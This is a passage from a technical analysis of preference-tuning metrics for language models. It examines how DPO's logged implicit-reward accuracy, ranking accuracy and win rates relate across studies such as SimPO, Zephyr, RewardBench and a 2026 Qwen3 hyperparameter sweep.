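| 0.01 | 100 nats | 0.313 | 100% | 98% |

The three logs are identical, yet one policy has barely changed the order of its pairs and another has corrected nearly all of them. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for beta, which covers the first two rows. The logged accuracy compares the policy with the reference model at any beta. The documentation's statement that DPO ignores the reference model as beta approaches zero is true of the constraint on the optimal policy, but not of this metric.

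A developer can measure ranking accuracy without an extra pass through the model, because the code already computes the policy's log-probability of both responses to calculate the loss. The developer only needs to count how often the chosen response has the higher log-probability.

### The SimPO comparison

Meng and colleagues made their comparison in the paper that proposes SimPO, the reference-free method mentioned earlier. Their default model for such analyses was Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They trained for one epoch and chose beta by searching over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

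Meng and colleagues then sorted the UltraFeedback training pairs into a two-by-two table by the order of DPO's implicit rewards and the order of the average log-probabilities per token. They describe the result in two slightly different ways. In their analysis, they write that "almost half" of the pairs with correctly ordered implicit rewards had the wrong likelihood order. Earlier in the paper, they write that only about 50% of the training pairs satisfied the condition that a correct reward order should imply a correct likelihood order.

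Later papers state the claim even more loosely. Yuan and colleagues cite it as an agreement of only about 50% between the implicit-reward order and the likelihood order. Agreement is a different quantity, because it also includes the pairs that both measures get wrong. If 800 of 1,000 pairs have the right implicit-reward order, and 52% of those (416) also have the right likelihood order, the two measures agree on those 416 pairs plus however many of the other 200 both get wrong. Agreement could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. "About half" fairly describes that range, but it is not a precise figure for agreement or for ranking accuracy.

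The result supplies a pairwise score for UltraFeedback, which the survey of open models by Chen and colleagues lacked. Poor generalization can't explain the result, since the model had trained on these pairs. The figure doesn't show how much DPO changed the rankings. If the fine-tuned model already ranked about half of the pairs correctly per token, DPO may have reversed few pairs, or it may have reversed many in both directions. Scoring the same pairs with the fine-tuned model and comparing the results pair by pair would distinguish these cases.

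#### Length after normalization

A bias towards long responses might explain Meng and colleagues' result. The usual bias towards short responses can't, because they used per-token averages. On held-out data, they measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability, where 1 would mean that longer responses always have the higher average. The correlation was 0.59 for the DPO model and 0.34 for the SimPO model, and they describe the fine-tuned model's correlation as similar to SimPO's. So DPO seems to have made the per-token likelihood favor long responses more than it did before.

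One possible reason is that DPO sums the gradients of all tokens in a response, so a long response influences the update more than a short one. SimPO divides by the length instead. If annotators tend to choose longer responses, a model trained with DPO may learn to give higher probability to text typical of long answers, including long answers that annotators rejected. A long rejected response could then have a higher log-probability per token than a short chosen one, even though its total log-probability is lower.

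This would mean that normalization reverses the length bias in a DPO model instead of removing it. But the correlation compares responses to different prompts, so it doesn't establish that length decides the order within pairs. Sorting the two-by-two table by the difference in length would test this directly.

#### Whether the per-token order affects generation

Meng and colleagues argue that the disagreement matters because the average log-probability is approximately what guides generation. That holds for beam search and for multiple-choice tests that pick the answer with the highest average. It holds less well for the benchmarks they used, where the decoding procedures don't compare the averages of complete responses. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline's, they sampled this model's answers token by token at a temperature of 0.7. On Arena-Hard,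 they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

In the Mistral setup, DPO also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 15.1%. A policy can therefore write better answers after DPO and still rank the two responses in a training pair in the wrong order about half the time.

#### Two meanings of reward accuracy

SimPO's reward is the average log-probability times a constant, so by definition it ranks responses in the same order as per-token likelihood. A logged "reward accuracy" of 80% in a SimPO run is therefore a length-normalized ranking accuracy of 80%, while the same entry in a DPO run is an implicit-reward accuracy.

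Meng and colleagues report that SimPO consistently reached a higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs. The comparison is a fair test of which reward better predicts the labels, but it does not show how much better SimPO ranks by likelihood, because DPO's reward accuracy is not based on a likelihood ranking.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes SimPO's reward as aligned with the likelihood order at generation time, which DPO often violates. The alignment holds only for per-token likelihood, since the SimPO model that Yuan and colleagues examined misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs by total log-probability.

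#### Later measurements

The closest later counterpart to the 2024 result comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose DPO-trained model ranked 55.9% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly by total log-probability. The two measurements differ in the base model, the treatment of length and whether the model had trained on the pairs, so neither replicates the other. Their similar results still make it less likely that the finding is an accident of one model or one way of handling length. However, both measurements used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on the same preference dataset, which is a narrow base for a general claim about DPO.

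### Zephyr's perfect accuracy

The best-known example of a very high logged accuracy predates these measurements. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used TRL to train the Zephyr model on UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.1. *Zephyr* reports that the model strongly overfitted after one epoch of DPO, "as indicated by perfect training set accuracies".

TRL records its metrics during training, scoring each pair just before the model learns from it. In the first epoch, every pair is new when TRL scores it, so the training accuracy is effectively an accuracy on unseen data. The near-perfect values appear from the second epoch on, when the model has already seen each pair's label.

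Tunstall and colleagues were surprised that the overfitting did not hurt the benchmark scores. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score answers from 1 to 10, and the first version of AlpacaEval measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of supervised fine-tuning | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| The same, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
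| The same, then three epochs of DPO (the final model) | 7.34 | 90.60% |

The AlpacaEval figures have reported errors of about one point each, so the first epoch of DPO made no detectable difference on that benchmark, even though the paper describes a large increase on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The rise in AlpacaEval over the next two epochs is too large for the errors to explain easily. The MT-Bench gains are harder to judge because Meng and colleagues found that this benchmark doesn't distinguish well between methods and that small differences on it may be random.

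More training was not always better. When Tunstall and colleagues had run supervised fine-tuning for more than one epoch, longer DPO training lowered performance.

The disagreement is somewhat less surprising because a perfect logged accuracy requires only that every pair have a positive implicit-reward margin, and a fraction of a nat is enough. A model that gets every label right, including the doubtful ones, has almost certainly memorized some of them, but it can do so without moving far from the reference model. The logged accuracy alone can't distinguish this mild overfitting from severe overfitting. The mean margin divided by beta would at least give the average size of the movement.

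Zephyr's 100% and the SimPO paper's 50% come from closely related runs that differ in length. Meng and colleagues deliberately followed Zephyr's pipeline, with the same base model and datasets, but they trained their model for one epoch of DPO, while the final Zephyr had three. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, ranking accuracy rose in the later epochs, after the validation loss had started to climb. The final Zephyr may therefore rank more of its training pairs correctly than the SimPO paper's model did, although we could not tell this from its logged accuracy.

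### Using a DPO model as a judge

The logged metric is arguably the right one if the policy and its reference model are used together as a reward model, for example to pick the best of several candidate answers. Such a system doesn't rank by likelihood, so ranking accuracy would be the wrong test for it.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability also has the practical advantage of removing much of the effect of length, since the reference model gives long responses low total log-probabilities too. Meng and colleagues likewise observe that DPO's reward normalizes for length implicitly, but only partially.

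The reply is sound within limits. Scores for different prompts are not comparable because the implicit reward leaves out the prompt term. The reply supports measuring implicit-reward accuracy on new pairs, but not relying on the accuracy logged during later epochs, which partly reflects memorized labels.

The different accuracies answer different questions:

| Question | Accuracy that answers it |
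|---|---|
| Has training shifted this policy towards the annotators' choices in its own data? | Implicit-reward accuracy on training pairs |
| Can the policy and its reference model together predict which new response people prefer? | Implicit-reward accuracy on held-out pairs |
| Does the policy give the preferred text the higher probability? | Ranking accuracy by total log-probability |
| Would a system that picks the candidate with the highest average log-probability pick the preferred one? | Length-normalized ranking accuracy |

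#### DPO models on RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) tests how well DPO models judge responses. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response that people have verified. The benchmark scores DPO models by the log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities, so their accuracy is the same metric as in the training log, computed on new pairs. The table compares two DPO models with Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model trained as a classifier.

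| Section of RewardBench | Zephyr-7B-beta | Tulu-2-DPO-7B | Starling-RM-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard (trick questions and close calls) | 62.7% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Safety | 61.0% | 73.3% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.9% | 71.8% | 88.5% |
| Older preference test sets | 52.2% | 47.7% | 71.4% |

The implicit reward of Zephyr-7B-beta, the model described in the Zephyr paper, ranks nearly all of the easy chat pairs correctly but is barely better than guessing on the older test sets. Perfect accuracy on the training pairs therefore did not predict accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, even when both were measured by implicit reward, as in the training log.

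The four older test sets include the helpful part of HH and a portion of SHP. Lambert and colleagues note that some of the reward models that did well on these sets had trained on the matching training data. The Starling models had not, so that training can't fully explain the gap. Model size isn't a good explanation either, because Tulu-2-DPO-70B has twice as many parameters as Starling-RM-34B but scored only 52.8%.

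If a DPO model is scored without its reference model, implicit reward accuracy becomes ranking accuracy by total log-probability. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports this reference-free score for Tulu-2-DPO-7B on two of the older datasets, with 46.1% on HH and 23.4% on SHP. With the reference model, Tulu averages 47.7% over all four sets. These figures cover different data, so they don't isolate the effect of the reference model. But the 47.7% average shows that the implicit reward is also close to chance on unfamiliar preference data. Low ranking accuracy on HH is therefore weak evidence that the two measures disagree there, since both may be low. The disagreement is best documented on the data a model has trained on.

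Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihoods removes the effect of length, but it can also make a DPO model's rankings less accurate by removing the reference model's existing preference for the correct response. Much of RewardBench's reasoning section consists of pairs of correct and faulty code that often differ by only one or two tokens. Length hardly matters for such pairs, and a competent model may prefer the correct version before any preference training. Suppose the reference margin on a pair is +5 and DPO, while training the model on something else, lowers the policy margin to +4. The correct code is still about 55 times as likely as the faulty code under the policy, but the implicit reward favors the faulty code.

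Accuracy depends on the test pairs at least as much as on the scoring method. On one adversarial part of the Chat Hard section, where the rejected answer responds to a similar but different instruction, Tulu-2-DPO-13B's implicit reward ranked the pairs correctly only 25% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, is harder throughout. It uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing those of existing benchmarks, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original.

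## Ranking accuracy and win rate within one training run

In two experiments with Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in a DPO run, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They concluded that the two measures agree only while the policy is close to the reference model. Later evidence is mixed. One study that varied beta found much the same pattern, while in another the two measures rose and fell together.

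### Checkpoints from a single run

For the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH with the same settings as in their flipping experiment. They followed the run from the start to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, about one epoch later. During the run, they measured ranking accuracy and had the model write 500 responses to prompts from the training data. AlpacaEval's automatic annotator, which uses GPT-4, compared these with the reference model's responses. A model that writes as well as its reference would have a win rate of 50%.

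Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first. Partway through the run, the win rate began to fall while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was also still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have had a model that wrote worse answers than an earlier checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues present these results as charts. They describe the two measures as highly correlated in the early phase but don't give a coefficient or specify where the turn comes. Ranking accuracy probably did not change much, since the flip rate in the earlier experiment implies a rise of at most about five points by this stage. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a dip of two or three points between neighboring checkpoints could be noise.

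If late checkpoints write longer answers, as DPO models often do, GPT-4's bias toward long answers would more likely hide the decline in win rate than cause it.

A bigger problem is that ranking accuracy rose throughout the run, just as the number of training steps did. Any quantity that keeps rising will move in the same direction as the win rate until the win rate peaks, and in the opposite direction once it falls. The experiment is good evidence that the win rate can peak before the loss reaches its minimum, but it doesn't show that ranking accuracy predicts the win rate any better than the number of training steps does. Showing that would require comparing checkpoints that have trained equally long but have different ranking accuracies.

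Win rate doesn't always peak in the first epoch. Zephyr's win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval was higher after three epochs of DPO than after one. Tunstall and colleagues did not report Zephyr's ranking accuracy, so we can't tell whether it rose along with win rate.

### Scaling the reference margin

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how much the reference model counts in the loss. They multiplied its term by a factor $\gamma$ (gamma):

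$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M_\theta - \gamma\, M_{\text{ref}})\big)\big]$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the policy margin and $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference margin. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss when $\gamma = 1$ and depends only on the policy margin when $\gamma = 0$. Nine versions of Pythia 2.8B were trained for five epochs each, with $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and the best model from each run was compared.

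The scaled loss is equivalent to DPO with a different reference model, whose probabilities are the original ones raised to the power $\gamma$ and then rescaled to sum to one. This flattens the reference model's preferences when $\gamma$ is below 1 and exaggerates them when $\gamma$ is above 1. Training still starts from the original model, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is no longer zero at the first step. The table shows the effect on the invented pair from earlier, with a reference margin of −20 and a beta of 0.1. The last column assumes that 75% of raters prefer the chosen response.

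| $\gamma$ | Gradient weight at the start | Gradient weight at the flip | Optimal policy margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.500 | +11 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | +1 |
| 1 (DPO) | 0.500 | 0.119 | −9 |
| 1.5 | 0.269 | 0.047 | −19 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.018 | −29 |

With a $\gamma$ of 0, training gives this misranked pair at least half of the maximum weight until the model ranks it correctly. With a $\gamma$ of 2, the pair starts with little weight, and the optimal policy would misrank it more severely than the reference model does. Most of the weight goes to pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. A large $\gamma$ should therefore keep ranking accuracy low almost by construction.

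The results resembled those of the first experiment. Among models whose weights had stayed near their starting point, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Models whose weights had moved farther had higher ranking accuracy but lower win rates. The two measures moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher. Ordinary DPO is just outside that range, which fits with the first experiment, where the two measures began to disagree within about an epoch of a DPO run.

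Only four of the nine models have a $\gamma$ of 1.25 or more, which leaves three changes between consecutive models to compare. If ranking accuracy and win rate each went up or down at random, they would move in the same direction all three times with a probability of one in eight. The claim that they move together when the reference model has a strong influence therefore depends mostly on its consistency with the first experiment.

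Chen and colleagues also ran every value of $\gamma$ with the best settings from their earlier DPO runs. This probably put the low values at a disadvantage. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B with the $\gamma = 0$ loss and found that this loss worked best with a beta of 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO. Chen and colleagues had tried beta values only up to 10.

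Without a reference model, beta determines how far training separates a pair after correcting its order. At a beta of 100, the gradient weight falls below 1% by the time the policy margin reaches 0.05 nats, so training on the pair practically stops once its order is correct. At a beta of 0.1, the weight doesn't fall that low until the margin reaches about 46 nats. Some of the poor win rates at low $\gamma$ may therefore come from pushing pairs much too far apart, which a larger beta would have prevented.

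### How a corrected pair can go with worse answers

Chen and colleagues speculate that optimizing the margin too strongly damages the model's ability to write good text, which it acquired mostly in pretraining. The loss contains the probabilities of only two fixed responses per prompt, so the model can widen the margin between them without making good text more likely.

As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. Two are the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data. The other two, one good and one rambling, are not in the data. The judge ranks the chosen response first, followed by the good unseen one, the rejected one, and the rambling one. If the policy and the reference model produce the same response, each gets half a win. Beta is 1.

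| | Reference model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Alternative policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 10% | 14% | 8% | 24% |
| Rejected response | 20% | 16% | 2% | 6% |
| Good unseen response | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Rambling unseen response | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Pair ranked correctly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.452 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | 53% | 34.5% | 60.5% |

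At the early checkpoint, probability has moved from the rejected response to the chosen one. The policy still ranks the pair incorrectly, but the policy margin and the win rate have both improved. By the late checkpoint, the chosen response is four times as likely as the rejected one, so the policy ranks the pair correctly, and the loss has fallen further. But the rambling response now has half of the probability, and the win rate is well below 50%.

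The alternative policy has the same loss as the late checkpoint, because the chosen response is again four times as likely as the rejected one, but its win rate is 26 points higher. Neither the loss nor ranking accuracy reflects this difference, because they depend only on the first two rows. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model is 0.58 nats for the late checkpoint and 0.14 for the alternative, so the RLHF penalty would be larger for the late checkpoint.

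#### Why distance from the reference model might matter

The divergence also limits how far the win rate can fall while the policy is close to the reference model. A win rate against the reference model is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over the policy's responses, and the reference model's own average is 50%. By Pinsker's inequality, the two averages can differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence in nats. With a divergence of 0.02, the win rate must be between 40% and 60%. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the inequality allows any win rate, and a DPO run on long responses probably reaches 0.5 early.

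The limit applies to gains as well as losses. It therefore explains why a policy close to the reference model can't be much worse than it, but not why win rate should rise along with ranking accuracy. For win rate to rise, the early updates must also raise the probability of other good responses. This seems plausible when a model first learns general things from the labels, such as answering the question instead of repeating it.

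#### Where the probability goes

In a real model, the rambling response stands for a huge number of texts that nobody has labeled. Liu and colleagues found a sign of where some of the probability goes when they compared the probabilities of individual tokens before and after DPO on Mistral 7B. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which ends a response, more than that of any other. A smaller beta lowered it further and generally led to longer outputs. Some tokens lost about 10 nats of log-probability on average, which makes them about 22,000 times less likely. A penalty on the whole response does little to prevent such a large change in a few tokens.

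Even at its best beta, the model trained with the loss that has no reference model gave responses about twice as long on average as those from the best DPO model, and 3.6 times as long as those from the model before preference training. It ranked 69.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with DPO's 60.5%, but scored only 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with DPO's 16.25. The loss is the same as Chen and colleagues' with a $\gamma$ of 0, so this result independently supports their second experiment. Liu and colleagues tuned beta separately for each loss, so a badly chosen beta can't explain the difference.

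The source of the responses may also matter. The HH responses come from Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters, almost 19 times the size of Pythia 2.8B. Pythia would rarely write such text itself, so changes in the probabilities of those responses may be a poor guide to what it does write. Responses sampled from the policy would at least be typical of its output. Consistent with this, *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that in experiments on math problems, DPO was more stable and performed best when both responses came from the policy itself. However, its results concern final performance and don't show whether ranking accuracy would track the win rate for longer on such pairs.

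None of this tests the mechanism directly. Changing $\gamma$ is an intervention, but it alters the weight on every pair, the optimum and the distance traveled at once. A more direct test would sample responses from checkpoints before and after the win rate peaks, then check whether the later checkpoint has shifted probability toward the kinds of responses that lose. Another test would train two models to the same divergence from the reference, one on pairs from the policy and one on pairs from elsewhere, and compare their win rates at equal ranking accuracy.

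### Lower betas on UltraFeedback

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to a replication, although they varied beta between runs instead of following checkpoints within one run. They trained Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B with DPO on UltraFeedback for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs by total log-probability. The AlpacaEval 2 score is so low because it is a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4's responses.

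| Beta | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.57 | 43.9% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.03 | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.29 | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.06 | 53.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.36 | 68.0% | Degenerate |

A smaller beta lets the policy move farther from the reference model. Ranking accuracy rises with each row down the table, while the AlpacaEval score mostly rises at first and then drops. This is the same pattern that Chen and colleagues found, but with larger models, another dataset and a different baseline. The benchmark has 804 prompts, so each score has a standard error of roughly one point. That makes the small differences between neighboring rows unreliable, but not the collapse in Tulu 2's score at a beta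 of 0.005.

The two models' win rates start to fall at different levels of ranking accuracy. At a beta of 0.01, both models rank 60.5% of pairs correctly, but this is Mistral's best setting, while Tulu 2 already scores below its starting point. Choosing beta by ranking accuracy alone would have meant using 0.005 for both models, which produced the worst of the five DPO versions of Mistral and an unusable Tulu 2.

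The table has the same weakness as the checkpoint experiment. Ranking accuracy changes steadily with beta, so beta would predict the scores as well as ranking accuracy does. The table does show that the later disagreement isn't specific to Pythia or HH.

### Ranking accuracy as a predictor

Some later work cites Chen and colleagues to justify using ranking accuracy as a proxy for win rate. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) propose a loss that gives more weight to misranked pairs, and they analyze it mainly by ranking accuracy. They argue that measuring win rate takes too many resources and is poorly suited to tracking a model during training, and they describe ranking accuracy as "a predictor of the downstream performance within a certain KL divergence range".

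The distance in Chen and colleagues' charts is how far the model's weights have moved from their starting values; they did not measure a Kullback-Leibler range. Distance in weights can differ a lot from Kullback-Leibler divergence, because weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on the output. RMSProp keeps its steps fairly even in size, so distance in weights within one run is probably a rough measure of training time. Neither paper specifies the range in which the prediction should hold, so a developer cannot tell whether a given model is inside it.

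Elsewhere in the paper, Deng and colleagues drop the condition and say ranking accuracy is the most important factor in the success of methods like DPO. Liu and colleagues' results contradict that stronger claim.

Deng and colleagues also treat two kinds of ranking accuracy as interchangeable. They define ranking accuracy by total log-probability, as Chen and colleagues do, but their loss uses per-token averages. They argue that the difference between the two responses has the same sign under both measures for the vast majority of methods. This fails for a length-normalized method when the responses differ enough in length. In the invented pair, for example, the policy ranks the responses correctly per token but not in total. A result about total log-probabilities therefore may not carry over to their per-token measure.

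Their own experiment supports ranking accuracy as a predictor better than the citation does. They trained Llama-3-8B with several values of beta and plotted ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs alongside length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Both rose, peaked at a beta of about 3 and then fell. Choosing beta by ranking accuracy would have worked well here, unlike in Liu and colleagues' runs.

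The two results may not be in direct conflict. Beta has a different role in AMaPO, where it multiplies per-token averages and also sets the size of an extra margin for poorly ranked pairs. Deng and colleagues attribute the decline at high beta to overly concentrated likelihoods, which make the model degenerate. In their runs, whatever damaged the writing also damaged the ranking of held-out pairs, but in Liu and colleagues' runs, the ranking could keep improving after the answers had begun to get worse. Until someone records ranking accuracy, win rate and divergence from the reference model at checkpoints of several runs, it is safer to respond to a rise in ranking accuracy by testing the model's answers than to assume they have improved.

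## Implicit-reward accuracy and win rate across models and methods

The implicit-reward accuracy logged during DPO training is a poor guide to which model will write better answers. Two large experiments in 2024 found almost no relationship between this accuracy and win rate. A test on newer models in October 2026 found that the logged accuracy matched benchmark results only in the smallest models. It is still useful for some purposes, such as checking whether a model has learned anything from its labels that carries over to new pairs.

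Both 2024 experiments build on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In that paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimized against the second model and tracked the gold score. Too much optimization against an imperfect stand-in can lower the true score, an effect they call overoptimization.

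### Better classifiers that write worse

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated why online training beats offline training when both start from the same preference labels. Offline training uses fixed pairs, as DPO normally does. In online training, the policy generates two responses to each prompt, a preference model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the result. They used the IPO loss for both, so the main difference was where the responses came from.

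The experiment had four steps:

1. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabeled the training pairs of four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat.
2. Offline policies with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabeled pairs.
3. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model first learned from the same pairs, then judged the policy's own responses.
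4. The golden model compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy.

The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets.

Tang and colleagues then measured the policies' implicit-reward accuracy on the relabeled training pairs. The offline policies' accuracy rose from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online policies' accuracy stayed just under 50%, although they wrote better answers.

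The online policies never trained on those pairs, so this contrast alone doesn't show that accuracy is useless for comparing DPO runs. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that better classification hurts generation. They found little correlation between accuracy and win rate among offline policies, which is the more relevant comparison.

That second result is less certain because the plotted policies come from a single run with default settings, and the accuracies tracked during training are estimates from 256 pairs, with a standard error of about 3 points. If the true accuracies also varied by about 3 points, this noise would shrink any correlation by roughly 30%, which could hide a moderate relationship but probably not a strong one.

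The experiment also tested whether offline policies wrote worse because they were poor classifiers. They were less accurate than the separate preference models, which reached 70% to 90% on their training data. But the more accurate offline policies didn't write noticeably better, so Tang and colleagues doubt that improving classification would close the gap in writing quality.

### Sixty-three runs on summarization

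*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) compares 63 combinations of model size, objective (DPO, IPO or SLiC) and beta (seven values). The models are Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The paper's version of SLiC applies the hinge loss to the implicit-reward margin, so unlike the original it uses a reference model.

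Every run lasted one epoch. The team used 256 held-out prompts to measure the loss, implicit-reward accuracy, divergence from the reference model and win rate. For the win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summaries with those in the dataset.

As the policies moved away from the reference model, win rates first rose and then fell. Policies that moved far often produced their best summaries after only a quarter of the epoch. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

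For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both classifying pairs and writing summaries. Among models of the same size, there was no discernible relationship. Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

A developer could therefore use accuracy to guess that the 6.9B model writes better than the 1B model, but not to choose among checkpoints of the 6.9B model.

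These findings are based on charts without correlation coefficients, and with 256 prompts, both measures have standard errors of around 3 points. But the win rates were precise enough to show a clear rise and fall, so noise in them can't fully explain the findings.

The win rate's rise and fall may explain why it doesn't correlate with accuracy. If accuracy keeps growing after the win rate peaks, as ranking accuracy did in Chen and colleagues' Pythia runs, pooling data from before and after the peak can give a correlation near zero even when accuracy predicts the win rate early on.

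### A 2026 test on Qwen3

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested the signals that developers use to choose DPO settings. They trained five Qwen3 models on about 259,000 pairs for one epoch, with 70 combinations of learning rate and beta in all. They scored every model on four chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

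The choice of settings separated the best and worst 4B models by about 295 Elo points, so the best would win an estimated 84.5% of direct comparisons against the worst. The worst settings left a model below its starting point.

The table shows how closely three signals' rankings of the settings matched the ranking by final average score over all eleven benchmarks. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. For held-out loss, a positive value means that lower loss went with better scores.

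| Qwen3 size | Logged training accuracy | Held-out loss | Benchmark scores after about 30% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.95 | −0.67 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 4B | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 8B | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The first two columns compare learning rates at the same beta, and the last column compares all settings. Logged accuracy ranks the settings almost perfectly for the two smallest models but is close to useless for the other models.

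Learning rate may explain the change. The 0.6B and 1.7B models did best with learning rates at or near the top of the tested range, while the larger models did best with lower ones. If a higher learning rate raises training accuracy at every size, choosing settings by accuracy means choosing the highest learning rate, which suits the small models. This is an inference, but it would explain both the near-perfect correlations and their disappearance.

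The accuracy results are also limited because each beta was tested with only a few learning rates, and because seven of the eleven benchmarks are not judged conversations, so the average isn't a win rate. Mahadik and colleagues separately compared held-out loss with the chat benchmarks, measuring how far the setting with the lowest loss fell short of the best one on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The average was 0.62, and for the 0.6B model the setting with the lowest loss scored worst of all. A random choice would average about 0.5 if scores were evenly spread.

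Each setting had only one training run, so some differences between neighboring settings may be chance. The chat rankings seem reliable for all but the smallest model. Rankings from two judge models had correlations of at least 0.90 from 1.7B upwards, but −0.27 at 0.6B.

### Weak and strong preferences

Some preference pairs contain a good answer and a terrible one, while others contain two answers of almost equal quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that ranks more of the close pairs correctly doesn't necessarily write the best answers.

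Their method, DPO-PoP, uses labels that show which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might judge, for example, that A beats B by more than C beats D. The loss for such a comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m_s - \text{clip}(m_w)\big)$$

where $m_s$ and $m_w$ are the implicit-reward margins of the stronger and weaker pair. The clipping keeps the second margin between zero and a fixed maximum. The gradient flows only through $m_s$, so training widens the stronger pair's margin and treats the weaker pair's as a target to beat.

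Chittepu and colleagues built the comparisons in two ways. Iterative sampling matches every pair with two weaker ones, so the model trains equally on all pairs. Random sampling draws two pairs and trains the model on the stronger one. If there were no ties, the strongest tenth of the data would then account for 19% of the training and the weakest tenth for 1%.

One study trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and measured implicit-reward accuracy on the dataset's test pairs. It also correlated the implicit-reward margins with the differences between UltraFeedback's scores, which it treated as the true margins. It used UltraRM, a larger reward model, to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO.

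| Method | Accuracy | Rank correlation with true margins | UltraRM win rate | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15% | 0.300 | 50% (baseline) | 11.74% |
| DPO with a fixed margin of 1 | 71.18% | 0.298 | 54.9% | 11.74% |
| DPO with the true margin | 71.85% | 0.345 | 61.3% | 12.40% |
| DPO loss multiplied by the true margin | 72.05% | 0.345 | 53.7% | 10.99% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 79.97% | 0.366 | 57.8% | 12.30% |
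| DPO-PoP, random | 71.09% | 0.369 | 62.4% | 14.24% |

Random sampling had the lowest accuracy but the highest win rate. Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points over plain DPO, but its win rate was lower than those of two methods with accuracies around 71% or 72%. It classified more of the weak pairs correctly than the other methods did, but fewer of the strong ones.

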